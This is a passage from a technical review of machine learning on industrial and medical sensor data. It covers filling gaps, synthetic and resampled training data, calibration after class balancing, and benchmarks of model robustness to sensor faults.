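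Deleting single values at random produces very short gaps. If each reading has a 30% chance of disappearing, the average gap is only 1.4 readings long, and about one gap in 50,000 lasts ten readings or more. When a substation's link fails for an hour, a sensor that reports once a minute loses 60 readings in a row. The middle of that gap is far from the neighbouring readings that make a short gap easy to fill.

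Longer gaps increase reconstruction error more for some methods than for others. When Kim and colleagues removed 30% of the energy record in blocks instead of scattered points, the error of one network, ImputeFormer, rose from 0.066 to 0.113, while MDTIM's rose from 0.044 to 0.053.

Random deletion also removes values regardless of whether they are ordinary or extreme. A sensor that fails above 85 °C leaves no readings above that temperature, so a filling method trained on its record will guess too low. The usual test would not reveal this error, because researchers can only hide and check recorded values. One intensive care dataset that Kim and colleagues used already lacked about 80% of its values. They hid some of the remaining 20% to score each method, so the scores do not measure how well it would estimate measurements that staff never took.

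Real gaps are likely to be harder to fill than random ones, which weakens the good results for filling from Kim and colleagues and from Tang. It strengthens the finding of Le Morvan and Varoquaux, who chose random gaps as the best case for accurate filling and still found only small gains. The gains were even smaller in their test with gaps that depended on the values. When the models had no indicators marking missing values, more accurate filling made predictions worse on average for XGBoost and one of the neural networks, probably because a model can recognise a mean as a filled value more easily than it can a realistic estimate.

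### Choosing a method

How to handle gaps depends first on whether anybody can retrain the model, and then on how long the gaps last compared with how fast the quantity changes. If a temperature can change by 2 °C a minute and the prediction can tolerate a 5 °C error in that reading, carrying the last value forward is safe for about two and a half minutes.

| Gap | Model that can be retrained | Fixed model |
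|---|---|---|
| Short | Leave it blank, or fill in a constant and add an indicator | Carry the last value forward, or interpolate if the record is already complete on both sides |
| Long, related sensors working | Start with blanks or a constant plus an indicator, and add regression or a neural network only if it improves the final predictions | Estimate from the related sensors, and average the predictions over several plausible fills |
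| Long, related sensors also silent | Leave it blank, and check accuracy on such cases separately | Withhold the prediction |

Gaps must be handled the same way when a retrained model is in use as they were in training. Filling them with a constant may work well in training, but it won't help if the control system later repeats the last value instead. Simple filling is usually preferable, but the engine results suggest that a separate repair step may be worthwhile when there are only a hundred or so machines to learn from and engineers have intact records for training the repair step.

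Methods for filling gaps assume that the gaps are random, or that the other sensors explain them. If the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, no filling method can be relied on to recover those values. A model retrained with an indicator of which values are missing can still predict well, provided the cause of the gaps stays the same.

With a fixed model, an engineer can run the prediction twice, using the lowest and highest plausible values for the missing reading. Suppose a bearing's temperature sensor stopped reporting at 84 °C, and the bearing could now be anywhere between 70 and 110 °C. If the model gives a 2% risk of failure at 70 °C and 3% at 110 °C, the gap hardly matters, but if the risk at 110 °C is 40%, somebody should measure the temperature.

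To compare the methods, a developer should hide stretches of data that match the real gaps in length and operating conditions, such as high load. They should score each method by the error of the final prediction, and use the reconstruction error only to help find what went wrong.

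## Adding synthetic data

Filling gaps repairs the record of an event that somebody was measuring. It can't help when the event itself is missing, as when a fleet has had only eight bearing failures. Developers then often add synthetic data, artificial records that come from a simulator, a resampling rule or a generative model. They have four main reasons:

- Failures are too few to learn from.
- Experiments would be unsafe. Nobody wants to short-circuit a live transmission line a thousand times to record the currents.
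- Records are private. A hospital may be able to share artificial patients when it can't share real ones.
- Classes are unbalanced, so a model can look accurate without ever predicting a failure.

Synthetic data can supply only information that is already in the real data or the simulator's physics. If all eight bearings in a dataset failed at the inner ring, no generative model trained on them will produce a realistic failure of the outer ring. A simulator can produce one because engineers know how a bearing moves. Resampling adds only an assumption, such as that a case halfway between two failures would also be a failure.

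### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator calculates sensor readings from equations. For a bearing with a cracked outer ring, it might work like this:

1. Calculate how often a ball hits the crack. With n balls of diameter d, running on a circle of diameter D around a shaft that turns f times a second, the simplest formula is (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D). Eight balls, 25 turns a second and d/D = 0.2 give 80 hits a second.
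2. Calculate the vibration that each hit causes and how fast it dies away.
3. Add the normal vibration of the machine and some sensor noise.
4. Label the result "outer-ring failure", and repeat with other speeds, loads and crack sizes.

Synthetic data has correct labels because the fault is chosen before the data is generated, whereas the labels in a maintenance log are rarely so reliable. One source of synthetic data is a digital twin, a simulator that engineers have adjusted to match one particular machine. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) describes a simpler method, which adds peaks to recordings of a healthy motor at the frequencies where theory predicts each fault would produce them.

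Engineers seldom know every parameter of the real system, so they often vary the uncertain ones at random, hoping that the real system falls within the range. This is called domain randomisation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Fault Detection* (2026) varied the loads, line lengths and fault locations of a simulated grid, and *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) generated 9,022 short circuits in a similar way.

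### Interpolating between failures

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, dates from 2002 and needs no physics. It picks a real failure, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other failures, chooses one of them at random, and places a new failure somewhere on the line between the two:

new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one failure had a temperature of 90 °C and a vibration of 6 mm/s, its neighbour had 100 °C and 8 mm/s, and λ is 0.3, the new failure has 93 °C and 6.6 mm/s.

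Interpolating between a failure and one of its five nearest neighbours works badly when failures are very rare. If the data contain only six failures, each one's five nearest neighbours are the other five, however different they are. A dry bearing at 95 °C and 2 mm/s might then be paired with a misaligned shaft at 60 °C and 10 mm/s. The point halfway between them, 77.5 °C and 6 mm/s, may describe a healthy machine.

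Interpolating between time series can also create unrealistic records. Suppose two jammed screws each show a torque spike of 10 newton-metres, one after two seconds and the other after four. Averaging the two records gives two spikes of 5 newton-metres, which no jammed screw would produce. Aligning the records first, for example at the moment the parts touch, makes this less likely.

SMOTE doesn't protect privacy well either. When λ is close to 0, the "artificial" patient is nearly a copy of a real one.

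### Adversarial networks and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an artificial window of readings, and the discriminator estimates how likely a window is to be real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on a mixture of real and artificial windows and updating the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for its output. A conditional GAN also takes a label, so a user can request a particular fault. According to *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (Alavi et al., 2026), developers have mainly used GANs on bearing data to add examples of rare faults. Some versions turn recordings of healthy bearings into recordings of faulty ones, for speeds or loads at which no failure is on record.

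A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each real reading x with random noise e:

noisy reading = √a × x + √(1 − a) × e

If x is 2.0 (in standard deviations from the mean), a is 0.64 and e is 0.5, the noisy reading is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. The network estimates the noise from the noisy window. To generate a new record, the program removes noise step by step, as CSDI does when it fills gaps, but starts from a record that is all noise. A label such as "died" usually guides the process.

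*TarDiff* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second form of guidance for generating synthetic intensive care records. At each step, it shifts the record in the direction that should most reduce a prediction model's error on a set of real patients.

### Tests, and why resemblance proves little

The most direct test of synthetic data is to train a model on them and test it on real data. *InterGenEHR+* (2026) does this for patients on machines that oxygenate their blood outside the body. It trains three kinds of classifier on synthetic patient records to predict death, tests them on real patients, and compares their scores with those of the same classifiers trained on real patients. This shows whether synthetic data can replace real data. Training on both and testing on real data shows whether synthetic data improve on real data alone, which matters more to a plant that already has some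 records.

Resemblance scores compare the synthetic records directly with the real ones. Some are based on whether each variable has the same distribution in both sets. Others are based on a classifier trained to tell real records from synthetic ones, and the synthetic data pass if the classifier does no better than chance.

A generator that copied its training data would get an excellent resemblance score but add no new information. Resemblance scores also mostly reflect the common cases. If 99% of the windows are normal, a generator that never produces a failure can still match the real data closely on average.

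Synthetic records can also look realistic but carry the wrong label. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained diffusion models on photographs, some of them mislabelled. The generated pictures matched their labels less often, mainly because the link between picture and label had weakened rather than because the pictures looked worse.

### Real, synthetic and mixed training compared

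Deng and colleagues compared training on data from real intensive care patients with training on data from artificial ones. They used eICU and MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. The table gives the AUROC on real patients.

| Data and task | Trained on real patients | Trained on five earlier generators' patients | Trained on TarDiff's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, death | 0.64 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.64 |
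| Boston, length of stay | 0.63 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.58 |
| eICU, death | 0.69 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.63 |
| eICU, length of stay | 0.66 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.62 |

On the Boston data, models trained on synthetic patients from the earlier generators predicted death little better than guessing. Models trained on TarDiff's patients matched those trained on real data on one task out of four, but TarDiff had an advantage because it was guided by real patients who were not in the real-only training set. Adding its synthetic patients to the real ones raised the F1 score for the rarer outcome from 0.056 to 0.108 on the Boston data and from 0.013 to 0.018 on eICU, but both scores are still very low on a scale from 0 to 1.

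For wearable devices, making simple changes to real recordings has worked better than adding data from a GAN. In *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition*, Ul Haq, Brusey and colleagues (2026) used motion sensors to recognise 16 construction tasks, testing on people whose data was not used in training. For the six people on whom they compared the two methods, adding GAN data cut accuracy by 0.1 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the classifier. Adding slightly stretched, rescaled or noisy copies of the real recordings changed it by −0.1 to +0.7 points. They suspect that the GAN, which was built for ordinary tables, did not preserve how each reading depends on the one before. Giving the model 30% of a person's own recordings helped far more, raising accuracy for the four weakest participants from 68.4% to 85.2%.

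Altered copies can also do harm. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of faults in small aircraft, compared several ways of making them for 19 classes. It reports an F1 score of 67.7% without copies, 76.5% after stretching and squeezing the time axis, and 41.7% after rescaling the sensor values at random. Changing the time axis is realistic because an engine's revolutions speed up and slow down in flight. Rescaling turns a normal temperature into an abnormal one but leaves the label unchanged.

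Adding synthetic data did not clearly improve accuracy in classifying glitches, the brief bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors. With about 15 examples per class, *Time-Domain Synthesis of Gravitational-Wave Detector Glitches using Class-Conditional Derivative Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports an accuracy of 85.7% with real data alone, 85.1% with duplicated real data and 86.5% with added GAN data. These differences are small enough to be chance. Training on synthetic data alone gave 80.2%.

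Load forecasters also have reason to be cautious about synthetic data. In *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) ran 4,218 experiments on seven datasets, including electricity use and transformer measurements. Their synthetic series were generic curves with cycles, trends and shocks, not imitations of any one dataset. When the full real data were available, adding synthetic series made forecasts worse in 67% of trials. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the average error fell by 2.3% for TimesNet and 1.6% for iTransformer, which combine information across channels. It rose by 8.1% for PatchTST and 19.2% for a simple linear model, which treat each channel separately.

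Cazaux and colleagues also cut the real data to 10% or 25%, where extra data should help most. Adding synthetic series improved TimesNet in only 4 of 16 cases. In the best case, TimesNet did as well with 10% of a weather record plus synthetic series as with the whole record (0.2841 against 0.2850). However, the 0.2841 comes from the best of several mixing ratios, and the added series also lengthened the training.

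Simulated machine faults have a better record. The review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes a study in which a mixture of simulated faults and a few real ones gave better diagnoses than real, simulated or GAN-generated data alone. We would expect this if a simulator adds physical knowledge and a GAN mostly rearranges existing data. But the researchers were proposing a method, and results reported in such cases are nearly always favourable. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a method for unbalanced data ranked their own method best.

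### Why a score of 90% can mean a risk of 8%

Many developers raise the share of failures in the training data to 50% by copying failures, adding synthetic ones or discarding normal cases. The model then learns that failures are common and overestimates the probability of failure.

Suppose 1% of real cases are failures, so there are 99 normal cases for each one. After balancing, each failure counts 99 times. If the model gives a case a score of 90%, there are nine failures for every normal case among similar cases in the balanced data. Dividing the nine by 99 gives one failure for every 11 normal cases, so the true risk is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The general correction is

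true odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

where π is the real share of failures, s is their share in training, and the odds are the probability divided by one minus itself. Here, 9 × (0.01/0.99) ÷ 1 = 1/11.

By the same formula, a score of 50% from the balanced model corresponds to a true risk of 1%. So if both models have learned the risks correctly, an alarm threshold of 50% on the balanced model flags the same cases as a threshold of 1% on a model trained on the original data. Developers who balance the data to catch more failures could often lower the threshold instead.

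The odds correction assumes that balancing changed only how common failures are. That is true when cases are copied or discarded at random, but SMOTE also changes what failures look like. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that the odds correction repaired models trained on fewer normal cases but not models trained with SMOTE. Recalibration, which fits a curve from the model's scores to the observed frequencies in real cases held back from training, did work for SMOTE. On five datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.021 with SMOTE plus recalibration. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the damage.

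Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested balancing on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients. On average, balancing did not improve the AUROC and made the predicted probabilities worse. The table shows the results for their two intensive care tasks. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The "same risk for everyone" row shows the score from predicting the average risk for every case, assuming the test data had the same share of events as the whole dataset.

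| Training data | Low blood sugar, 1.85% of readings: Brier score | AUROC | Death within 48 hours, 4.6% of patient-days: Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| Original | 0.016 | 0.88 | 0.034 | 0.89 |
| Rare cases copied | 0.017 | 0.86 | 0.037 | 0.88 |
| SMOTE | 0.020 | 0.88 | 0.35 as printed, probably 0.035 | 0.88 |
| Common cases discarded | 0.118 | 0.91 | 0.155 | 0.88 |

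Discarding common cases made the predicted probabilities several times worse than assuming the same risk for everyone, although the AUROC hardly changed or even rose. Copying rare cases did little damage to these tree-based models, probably because they can isolate the copied cases. It did much more damage to a logistic regression that predicted coronary artery disease, raising the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201.

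### SMOTE against cheaper remedies

SMOTE's apparent benefit depends on the measure and the type of model. Intharah and colleagues compared it with no resampling across many datasets and types of model. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons on a measure that balances the two kinds of error at a fixed threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. With two strong types of model, tuning the threshold worked better than SMOTE even on the first measure, and weighting rare cases more heavily in training worked about as well. Weaker models can gain more. In an independent benchmark of 104 datasets cited by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881.

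*Improving Failure Prediction in Aircraft Fastener Assembly Using Synthetic Data* (Lahr, Savazzi and colleagues, 2025) is a rare industrial comparison on real sensor records. A robot fitted 479 threaded collars, 61 of which jammed. The researchers trained five kinds of neural network on force, torque and rotation, and tested them on 96 real assemblies. The table shows the share of jams each network caught.

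| Network | Original data | Jams weighted more heavily | Balanced with SMOTE | Four times as much data, using SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | 0% | 48% | 17% | 17% |
| LSTM | 0% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| Transformer | 0% | 36% | 75% | 0% |
| Vision transformer | 0% | 1% | 92% | 25% |

Lahr and colleagues conclude that SMOTE is more effective and more stable than weighting, and the 92% is the best result in the table. But weighting caught more jams in two of the five networks and at least as many in a third, and quadrupling the data cut the share of jams the transformer caught from 75% to 0%. The test set probably contained only about 12 jams, so each one changes the score by about 8 percentage points. The networks that scored 0% may still have given jams higher probabilities than good assemblies. If a network put the probability of a jam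 at 30% for every jammed assembly and 5% for every good one, it would never choose "jammed" as the likeliest outcome, but an alarm set at 20% would catch every jam. The study doesn't report a test of lower thresholds.

Many published gains from SMOTE may come from mistakenly adding synthetic failures before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some failures in the test set then lie between two failures in the training set, which makes the test too easy. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applied papers make this mistake. In 46 of the 110 applications they read in full, the test data had been resampled, which inflates precision. Fewer than two in a hundred alarms from the turbine model described earlier are real, but on a balanced test set its precision would be 95%.

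### From the simulator to the field

Most machine learning studies of grid faults use simulated data, because real records are scarce and companies restrict access to them. *Robustness of Spatio-temporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Location* (2026) used 2.5 million simulated windows of 20 milliseconds, half of which contained a fault. If only one real window in a million contained a fault, a score of 99.9% from a model trained on this mixture would mean a 0.1% chance of a fault after the odds correction.

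*EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for grid protection, warns that its simulated results do not show how a model would perform on field measurements. Its simulations do not fully represent the behaviour of real equipment, measuring devices and communication links. Tests described as real-time can have the same limitation. *F2GAN* (2025) tested its fault detector for small grids on a real-time simulator, which also supplied the training data for its GAN.

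In studies that compare them, simulated signals only partly match measured ones. The digital twin of a motor in *Bi-directional digital twin prototype anchoring with multi-periodicity learning for few-shot fault diagnosis* (2026) reproduced the shape of the current and the expected signs of each fault, but not all the details. The study concludes that simulated data can support a diagnosis but should not replace measurements. The mismatch can also differ between faults, and *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that no single fixed simulation can then suit all of them. For example, adjusting a simulator to make outer-ring faults more realistic may make inner-ring faults that already look realistic less so.

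Building physical laws into a generative model makes its synthetic data better for training, but still not as good as the true data. *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets* (2025) forced its artificial grid states to balance power at each node. Models trained on these states made smaller errors than models trained on unconstrained states, but did worse than models trained on the true data.

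Simulated records are also often too clean. Suppose every synthetic window is a failure with no gaps, while the real windows are nearly all normal and each lack a few readings. A model can then learn that a complete record means a failure. Developers can avoid this by simulating normal operation too and copying the gaps and noise of the real sensors onto the simulated data. Some generators produce gaps themselves. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) describes *HealthGen*, which generates intensive care records whose missing values depend on the patient's condition.

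### Generators trained on faulty records

Synthetic data generated from flawed records usually reproduces the flaws. If a machine heats up through 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 °C but its sensor fails at the last two, SMOTE never produces a temperature above 80 °C, because it places every new case between recorded ones. A GAN or diffusion model might go slightly beyond the recorded range, but it has no data on what happens there. A simulator with the right heat equations could produce the missing readings.

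*Closing the Loop* (2026) fills the gaps in incomplete records, then alternates between training a generator on the filled data and using the generator to improve the filled values. On a measure of how much the output differs from real data, the method scored 0.027, compared with 0.003 to 0.009 for a generator trained on complete data. Like the tests of filling methods, this test can't measure how well the method handles readings that no sensor ever recorded.

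Adding synthetic failures multiplies wrong labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 windows, 99 of the 199 failure labels were false. Balancing the classes takes 9,602 synthetic failures, and about 4,800 of them would start from a window that was really normal. About half of the failure labels are still false, but the model now has thousands of examples of healthy machines labelled as failing. Weighting the failures more heavily has much the same effect, so developers need to check the labels before they use any of these methods.

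## Testing a model against sensor faults and training it to withstand them

Developers can use simulated faults to test a finished model as well as to add training examples. They corrupt the model's inputs and measure how much worse its predictions become. This is usually the only practical test, because real sensor faults are rare and seldom come with a record of the true value.

### How a stress test works

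Suppose a model forecasts electricity load from six channels, one of which is air temperature. Its root mean squared error on undamaged test data, called its clean error, is 100 MW. A tester then adds a bias to the temperature readings, increases the bias in steps, and compares each forecast with the actual load. The actual load must remain the target because a thermometer fault doesn't change how much electricity people used.

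| Severity | Bias added | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 MW |
| 0.25 | 3 °C | 110 MW |
| 0.5 | 6 °C | 150 MW |
| 0.75 | 9 °C | 220 MW |
| 1 | 12 °C | 320 MW |

The average error over the four faulty rows is 200 MW. Dividing it by the clean error gives a degradation ratio of 2, where 1 would mean no loss of accuracy.

The tester repeats this for other faults. If noise gives a ratio of 1.3 and a stuck thermometer gives 2.7, the average of the three ratios is 2.0 and the worst-case degradation is 2.7. It helps to report both figures because an average can hide one disastrous fault among several harmless ones.

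Neither figure shows how severe a fault must be to make the model useless. To find that, the tester compares the model's error with that of a naive predictor that always gives the average load. If the naive predictor's error is 250 MW, the model's crossing severity is 1, because its error there reaches 320 MW. A model with a crossing severity of 0.1 becomes useless under much milder faults.

The ratio can mislead on its own, because the naive predictor ignores every sensor and therefore has a perfect ratio of 1.

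### MuViS-C: the fragile model is often the accurate one

Brandt and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale in September 2026. Their benchmark, MuViS-C, has nine datasets, including heart rate, battery charge, air quality, tyre temperature and a simulated chemical plant. It applies ten types of fault to one channel at a time, at 20 severities. For the six-channel heart-rate model, that makes 1,200 tests. At full severity, a bias shifts the channel's readings by three standard deviations.

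They compared two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) with four neural networks. The table's two error columns show each model's error divided by the best model's error on the same dataset, averaged over the nine datasets, so 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Clean error | Degradation ratio | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
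| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| TST (a Transformer) | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| ModernTCN (a convolutional network) | 1.03 | 2.11 | 1.40 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data and the least robust. Five of the six models did worse than the naive predictor in at least one setting on every dataset. The sixth, xLSTM-Mixer, did so on all but two.

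Under faults, ModernTCN's average heart rate error was less than half of XGBoost's, so XGBoost's lower ratio of error under faults to clean error is not a good reason to choose it. Faults raised ModernTCN's error from 2.41 to 5.27 beats per minute, a ratio of 2.19, and XGBoost's from 9.52 to 12.38, a ratio of 1.30. The clean errors here are calculated by dividing each model's error under faults by its ratio.

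On tyre temperature the same two models come out the other way round.

| Task | Model | Clean error | Average error under faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.19 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 | 1.30 |
| Tyre temperature (degrees) | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.84 |
| Tyre temperature (degrees) | XGBoost | 3.7 | 4.4 | 1.19 |

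For the tyres, always predicting the average gives an error of about 8.3 degrees, and ModernTCN's error on an average fault was higher. Anyone choosing a model by clean error alone would have picked it. The tyre dataset has only 1,384 training examples, which may partly explain ModernTCN's poor result under faults.

The type of fault matters as much as the model. Across all the models tested, a stuck value raised the error by 92% on average and a bias by 81%, while isolated outliers raised it by 19% and a soft form of saturation by 7%. ModernTCN crossed at the lowest severity, 0.05, on four datasets, but the bias at that severity, 0.15 standard deviations, may not be the cause. A stuck channel loses all its information at any severity, because severity sets only the value at which it sticks. On the tyre data, replacing one channel with its average already pushed ModernTCN's error to 11.2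 degrees, so the stuck value is the more likely cause there.

Brandt and colleagues do not test why the trees withstand faults so well, but the way trees work suggests a reason. Each split in a tree depends only on whether a reading is above or below a threshold, so once a faulty reading has crossed that threshold, a larger error has no further effect at that split. A linear model that adds 500 MW per degree would turn a 12 °C bias into an extra 6,000 MW, whereas a tree can't predict a load far outside the range in its training data.

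### SensorFault-Bench: forecasts for a wind turbine and a transformer

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts rather than estimates of the present. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, dates from May 2026 and uses records from a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, road traffic in California and air pollution in Beijing. Each model receives 96 hours of readings, then forecasts the turbine's power or the pollution for the next 6 hours, or every channel of the transformer or traffic record for the next 96 hours.

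Six of the eight faults are bias, shrinking amplitude, noise, spikes, stuck sensors and missing data. The other two stretch or compress part of the record in time, as happens when a logger samples at the wrong rate. Most of the faults affect more channels as severity increases, up to half of the channels.

The scores are mean squared errors, so doubling the error gives a ratio of 4 here but 2 in MuViS-C, and the two benchmarks' ratios are not directly comparable. The "worst ratio" below is the largest of the eight ratios, each averaged over all severities.

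| Model | Turbine: clean | Worst ratio | Under worst fault | Transformer: clean | Worst ratio | Under worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an earlier value | 0.389 | 1.32 | 0.514 | 0.634 | 1.29 | 0.817 |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.340 | 1.26 | 0.428 | 0.438 | 1.25 | 0.548 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.346 | 1.06 | 0.368 | 0.664 | 1.06 | 0.707 |
| ModernTCN | 0.336 | 1.18 | 0.397 | 0.462 | 1.22 | 0.562 |
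| TSMixer | 0.353 | 1.26 | 0.443 | 0.475 | 1.17 | 0.555 |
| PatchTST | 0.354 | 1.20 | 0.426 | 0.431 | 1.31 | 0.566 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 1.16 | 0.466 | 0.496 | 1.45 | 0.718 |

On the turbine data, ModernTCN had the lowest clean error and the GRU's was 3% higher, but under its worst fault, the GRU's error was 7% lower than ModernTCN's. The shift was larger on the traffic data, where PatchTST's clean error was 21% below ModernTCN's (0.453 against 0.575) but its error under the worst fault was 4% higher.

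Choosing by the ratio would have picked the wrong model for the transformer. The GRU had the best ratio, 1.06, but its clean error was higher than that of a forecast that repeats the previous day's values. DLinear had the lowest error under faults.

These reversals depend on how severe the tester expects faults to be. Windmann and colleagues first treated all severities as equally likely, for an average of one half. When they gave mild faults more weight, lowering the average to a third, the GRU's lead on the turbine disappeared (0.357 against 0.356 for ModernTCN) and PatchTST moved ahead on traffic (0.624 against 0.666). So the ranking on clean data was a reasonable guide for these two datasets if faults are mostly mild, but a poor one if they are often severe.

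The ratio also depends on how easy the task is. In forecasts six hours ahead, the models' worst ratios were between 5.6 and 7.5 when they predicted only the transformer's oil temperature, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 when they predicted all seven channels. Oil temperature changes slowly, so a model with good readings makes very small errors, and any fault multiplies them. PatchTST's squared error rose about sixfold, from 0.018 to 0.112, but this was still less than half its error of 0.243 on clean data for all seven channels.

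### A foundation model and stuck sensors

Chronos-2 is a time-series foundation model, trained on many series so that it can forecast a new one without further training. This might appeal to plants with few records of their own. In SensorFault-Bench, however, it was a poor choice for the turbine even without faults, since its error (0.401) was higher than that of repeating the last value (0.389). On the Beijing data, the two errors were about equal.

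It did better on clean traffic data, where it ranked third of seven. But stuck sensors gave it a worst ratio of 1.91 on traffic, the highest of any model, and also the highest ratio on the transformer.

Windmann and colleagues suggest that a stuck channel gives no sign of a fault, so Chronos-2 has to infer from context whether a flat stretch means a broken sensor or a steady process. A network trained on the plant's own data has at least learned how steady that process usually is. The researchers did not test this explanation, and Chronos-2 was the only foundation model they tested, without adapting it to the data.

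*Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group, compared nine types of model on six datasets, including one from a water treatment plant. It also found that the most accurate model was not the most robust. For each fault, it averaged the ratio of error on clean data to error on faulty data, then multiplied these averages to get a robustness score, where 1 means no loss of accuracy. DLinear had the lowest forecasting error (0.26) but the worst robustness (0.28), while the LSTM had the best robustness (0.64) but nearly twice DLinear's error (0.50). Missing data did the most harm of the faults tested.

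Because the scores multiply the effects of ten faults, they look worse than the damage from a typical fault. If the effect is spread evenly, a score of 0.28 means that each fault raises the error by about 14%, and 0.64 means about 5%. By this rough estimate, DLinear would still forecast better than the LSTM under a typical fault. DLinear's bad reputation has not held up well across datasets either. In the 2026 benchmark, it had the highest worst-case ratio on the Beijing data and the lowest on traffic. A model type's results on one dataset evidently don't carry over to another, so a plant has to run the test on its own data.

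### Which sensors a grid protection model can lose

When a short circuit occurs on a power line, engineers want to know which of the three phases it involves (fault classification) and how far along the line it is (fault location). *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* shows that the two tasks need different sensors. The simulated grid has eight relays, each measuring current and voltage on all three phases, for a total of 48 channels. A small neural network receives 50 milliseconds of readings at a time.

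| What is missing | Classification (F1 score, 1 is perfect) | Location error (% of line length) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| All voltages | 0.99 | 13.4 |
| All currents | 0.99 | 20.6 |
| One phase | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8 |
| One whole substation | about 0.99 | 9.2, 10.7 or 15.9 |
| Most of the samples (400 a second instead of 6,400) | 0.985 | 8.2 |
| Nearly all of the samples (100 a second) | 0.89 | 14.7 |

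On a 50-kilometre line, losing the current measurements would raise the average error in locating a fault from about 4 km to 10 km, so a crew looking for a fallen tree would have more line to search.

Physics explains most of this. A conventional distance relay locates a fault by dividing voltage by current. If the voltage at the relay is 20 kV, the current is 2 kA and the line has 0.4 ohms per kilometre, the impedance is 10 ohms and the fault is 25 km away. If either measurement is missing, the relay can't calculate the distance. Classifying a fault only requires comparing the phases, which can be done with either currents or voltages. But a short circuit between phases B and C differs from one involving all three mainly in what happens on phase A, so a model without phase A data confuses the two.

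When the researchers simulated short interruptions by setting all the channels to zero, performance did not drop on either task for gaps of up to 20 milliseconds, and a 40-millisecond gap raised the location error only to 8.1%.

These results probably come from a model that was prepared for the missing data. Changing the sampling rate changes the number of inputs, so the researchers must have retrained the network or stretched the data to fit. An unprepared network is also unlikely to keep an F1 score of 0.99 after losing half its channels. If they retrained it for each condition, the table shows how much information each sensor provides, and a sudden failure in service would reduce performance more than it does in the table.

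### Training on damaged data

There are four common ways to prepare a model for faults. The simplest is sensor dropout, in which the training program blanks whole channels at random so that the model can't rely on any one of them.

A small example shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure the same quantity x, expressed as a difference from its average, and a linear model has to predict x. Ordinary training may settle on A alone, with weights of 1 and 0. This is perfect until A fails and reads 0, and then the model predicts 0. Now suppose that in training A works alone, B works alone, or both work, with equal probability. By symmetry both sensors get the same weight w, and the training error is proportional to

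2(1 − w)² + (1 − 2w)²

which is smallest at w = 2/3. If one sensor fails, the model predicts two-thirds of x, which is much better than nothing. If both work, it predicts 4/3 of x, which is a third too high. The model pays for its insurance every day, including the days when nothing breaks. With a lower dropout rate the premium is smaller. If each sensor drops out only 20% of the time, w falls to about 0.56 and the excess to 11%. A model that also receives missingness indicators could in principle avoid the cost.

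Adversarial training looks for the small input errors that most harm a model's predictions and trains the model on them. For each training window, the program moves every reading a little in whichever direction increases the model's error, and repeats this several times while keeping each reading within a set limit of its original value. If a model predicts 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the limit is 0.1, the prediction can shift by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. Smaller coefficients would reduce this shift, so training favours models that react less strongly to their inputs.

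Fault augmentation adds realistic faults, such as drift or lost packets, to the training data. It works best if the developer correctly guesses which faults will occur. In self-supervised pretraining, the developer first trains a network to restore readings that a program has blanked, shifted or made noisy, which needs no labels. The developer then trains a small extra part to make predictions from what the network has learned. *From Faults to Features* introduced the version that Brandt and colleagues tested, in which the program's changes imitate common sensor faults.

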